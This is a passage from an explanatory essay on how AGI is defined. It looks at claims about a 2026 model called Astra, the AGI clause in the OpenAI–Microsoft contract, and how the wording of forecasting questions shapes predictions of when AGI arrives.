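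Brockman left the date of AGI's arrival open, as well as the standard for it. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman wrote a few days later that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. A claim that could apply to any of three successive models fits a gradual arrival much better than a threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

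Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. The Next Web points out that he gave no definition, and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and sold the chips that trained Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, and that is a reason to want better evidence, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

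It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. According to TechSpot (2026), he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw in the first. OpenClaw is a harness that can run different models, so that announcement fits the view that AGI can be assembled from parts. Astra is a model, so the second fits the view that AGI arrives as a single system. Huang has not said what the two have in common.

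ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. That was consistent with its own definition and with its warning, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Success at one family of games, with any harness, covers only a small part of the definition's "any skill a human can".

Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the post "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Business Today reports that he then produced a ten-point list and thought Astra met one or two of the points. A repost of his comments in *On Progress Toward AGI* explains that the ten tasks come from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

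Few well-educated adults could do either. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at a single educated person and explicitly not at the combined skills of all educated people. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of shifting the debate from that definition to a list in which several items look more like superintelligence. That criticism of the list is fair, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the definition Marcus helped to write, and Astra would probably fail it for lack of memory.

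Marcus made the same underlying complaint before Astra. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which it describes as the historical core of the idea. That standard is reasonable, but it needs a test, because without one a critic can reject any result as a benchmark score. Enthusiasts who leave AGI undefined create a similar problem, since they can accept any result as AGI.

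| Who | Position on Astra | Standard behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch announcement | No claim of AGI | None needed |
| Brockman | "I think we're there" | Unclear; press reports give two different OpenAI definitions |
| Huang | AGI has arrived | None given |
| ARC Prize | Progress, but no claim of AGI | Learning any human skill with human efficiency |
| Marcus | Falls short | Real-world flexibility, and ten tasks from a bet |

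### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a declaration of AGI would have had consequences worth billions of dollars, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had a contract that ended its rights to use OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *agi (disambiguation)* cites a report in The Information that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating $100 billion in profits. Accountants could apply this test, but it is a poor definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

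The companies have since rewritten the arrangement twice. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause alone, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, but OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. The companies published no definition for the panel to apply.

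In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a further change. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how its technology progresses. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can also sell its products through other cloud companies, so it offered Astra through Amazon's cloud service as well as Microsoft's.

A verdict on AGI has therefore lost most of its effect on payments between the two companies. Brockman's statement in September did not cut off Microsoft's access or end OpenAI's payments. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. The contract shows why these questions matter. Its test for AGI changed from a reported profit figure to a panel's judgement, and then mostly stopped mattering, without any change in what scientists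 knew about intelligence.

### What the forecasting questions require

Forecasters also need a definition of AGI, and a forecast can put AGI far in the future simply because the question's criteria are hard to meet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two prominent questions on when the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Both require "a single unified software system".

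The weakly general system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chat programs last held in 2019;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
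- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Current models could easily do the mathematics. The condition on training data is harder to meet, because developers train language models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams. Somebody also has to run the tests and publish the results, so the forecast is partly about whether anyone will choose to build and test a system that fits the rules.

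The requirements for the general system are much harder:

- It must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which expert questioning is meant to unmask it.
- It must be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic equipment.
- On a broad set of exam questions by Hendrycks and co-authors, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
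- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS, with one answer to each.

Metaculus expects a "unified" system to be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. The system must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like those in the list. A model with a general-purpose harness should meet this condition because one model would do all the reasoning, while four specialized systems behind a router should fail it. Specialized systems with a good orchestrator are harder to classify, because the orchestrator might be able to explain the work of all the others.

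The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, whether and when most of the panel will vote that AGI exists. Its standard for AGI is an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That corresponds roughly to the "Expert" level in *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al.). *Levels of AGI* matches the usual meaning of AGI with "Competent", one level lower.

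In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" means without help from people, so the machines can still use tools. AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. The plural "machines" means no single machine has to do everything.

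### One imagined network, five resolutions

Suppose a network of specialised agents does most of the world's office work in 2035. No single agent could do most of that work alone, and robots are still clumsy. An advocate of the assembled view would probably call this AGI. The table below shows how the questions would resolve in this world. Its last column covers a second world, where the network does all work, including physical work, but still no single agent is generally capable.

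| Question | Median | Network does most office work | Network does all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | August 2028 | Yes, if any one agent passes all four tests | Yes, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, general | October 2032 | No, because of the model car | Only if the network counts as unified |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | No, because "most" is not "every" | Yes, if most of the panel accepts a network as an AGI |
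| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2047 | No, because of physical and remaining office tasks | Yes, if the network is also cheaper |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | 2116 | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the network is also cheaper |

The Metaculus medians come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Both sets of medians predate Astra. Aguilera Briones cites the two AI Impacts medians and a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

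In the first world, it hardly matters whether the network counts as one system, because four of the five questions resolve negatively for other reasons. The weakly general question could resolve positively because of a single agent that plays an old video game and passes three exams, regardless of the network that transformed office work. In the second world, the requirement for a unified system could decide how the general Metaculus question resolves, and perhaps how the panel votes.

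In the first world, whether the network met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would be a close call. If office work made up 60% of the value of all work and the network outperformed people at 80% of office work, it would outperform them at 48% of all work by value, just short of "most". A slightly higher estimate of office work's share would reverse the result.

### How much of the gap comes from wording

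Differences in wording can easily explain why the two Metaculus medians are about four years apart. Forecasters expect a longer wait for a system that can also build a model car and fool a determined interviewer. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation, which is a plausible reason for its later dates too, since falling short in just one occupation could delay the date by years.

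Part of the difference also comes from how the medians are reported. The institute's expert panel gave a median 80% chance that its members would agree on AGI before 2100, and its median year of 2050 assumes that they will. A forecaster with exactly those views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). That chance would reach 50% some years later, when the conditional chance reached 62.5%. Comparing 2050 directly with an unconditional median therefore makes the experts look more confident than they are.

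In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for full automation of occupations was 69 years later than the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. This result is harder to explain, because occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come at the same time or earlier. The survey randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so a difference in expertise is an unlikely cause. Respondents seem to have reacted to what each question brought to mind. They may have pictured steady technical progress when asked about tasks, and a much longer struggle when they imagined the end of every job from surgeon to plumber.

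A more careful definition would not remove this effect of wording. Because of it, two forecasts can differ widely even when their questions mean nearly the same thing.

Other differences can't come from wording. AI Impacts asked the same question about high-level machine intelligence in 2022 and 2023, and the median forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. The definition had not changed, so the 13-year shift must reflect what the researchers had learned in between, or who answered. Similarly, the institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their forecasts still differed by three years.

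The 18-year gap between the general Metaculus question and the institute's experts probably has several causes. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part and may be more optimistic about AI than an invited panel. The questions also differ, since one requires robotics and the other requires excellence in every office profession, so neither is just a harder version of the other. A forecasting organisation could separate these causes by putting both questions to the same people, in random order, and comparing the answers.

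Disagreement over whether AGI can be assembled from specialised parts or must be a single learner explains surprisingly little of the spread in forecasts. Only the Metaculus questions explicitly require a unified system, which should make them harder to satisfy, yet their medians are the earliest. Forecasters evidently see other conditions, such as the number of occupations and the level of skill required, as much bigger obstacles than the requirement for a unified system.
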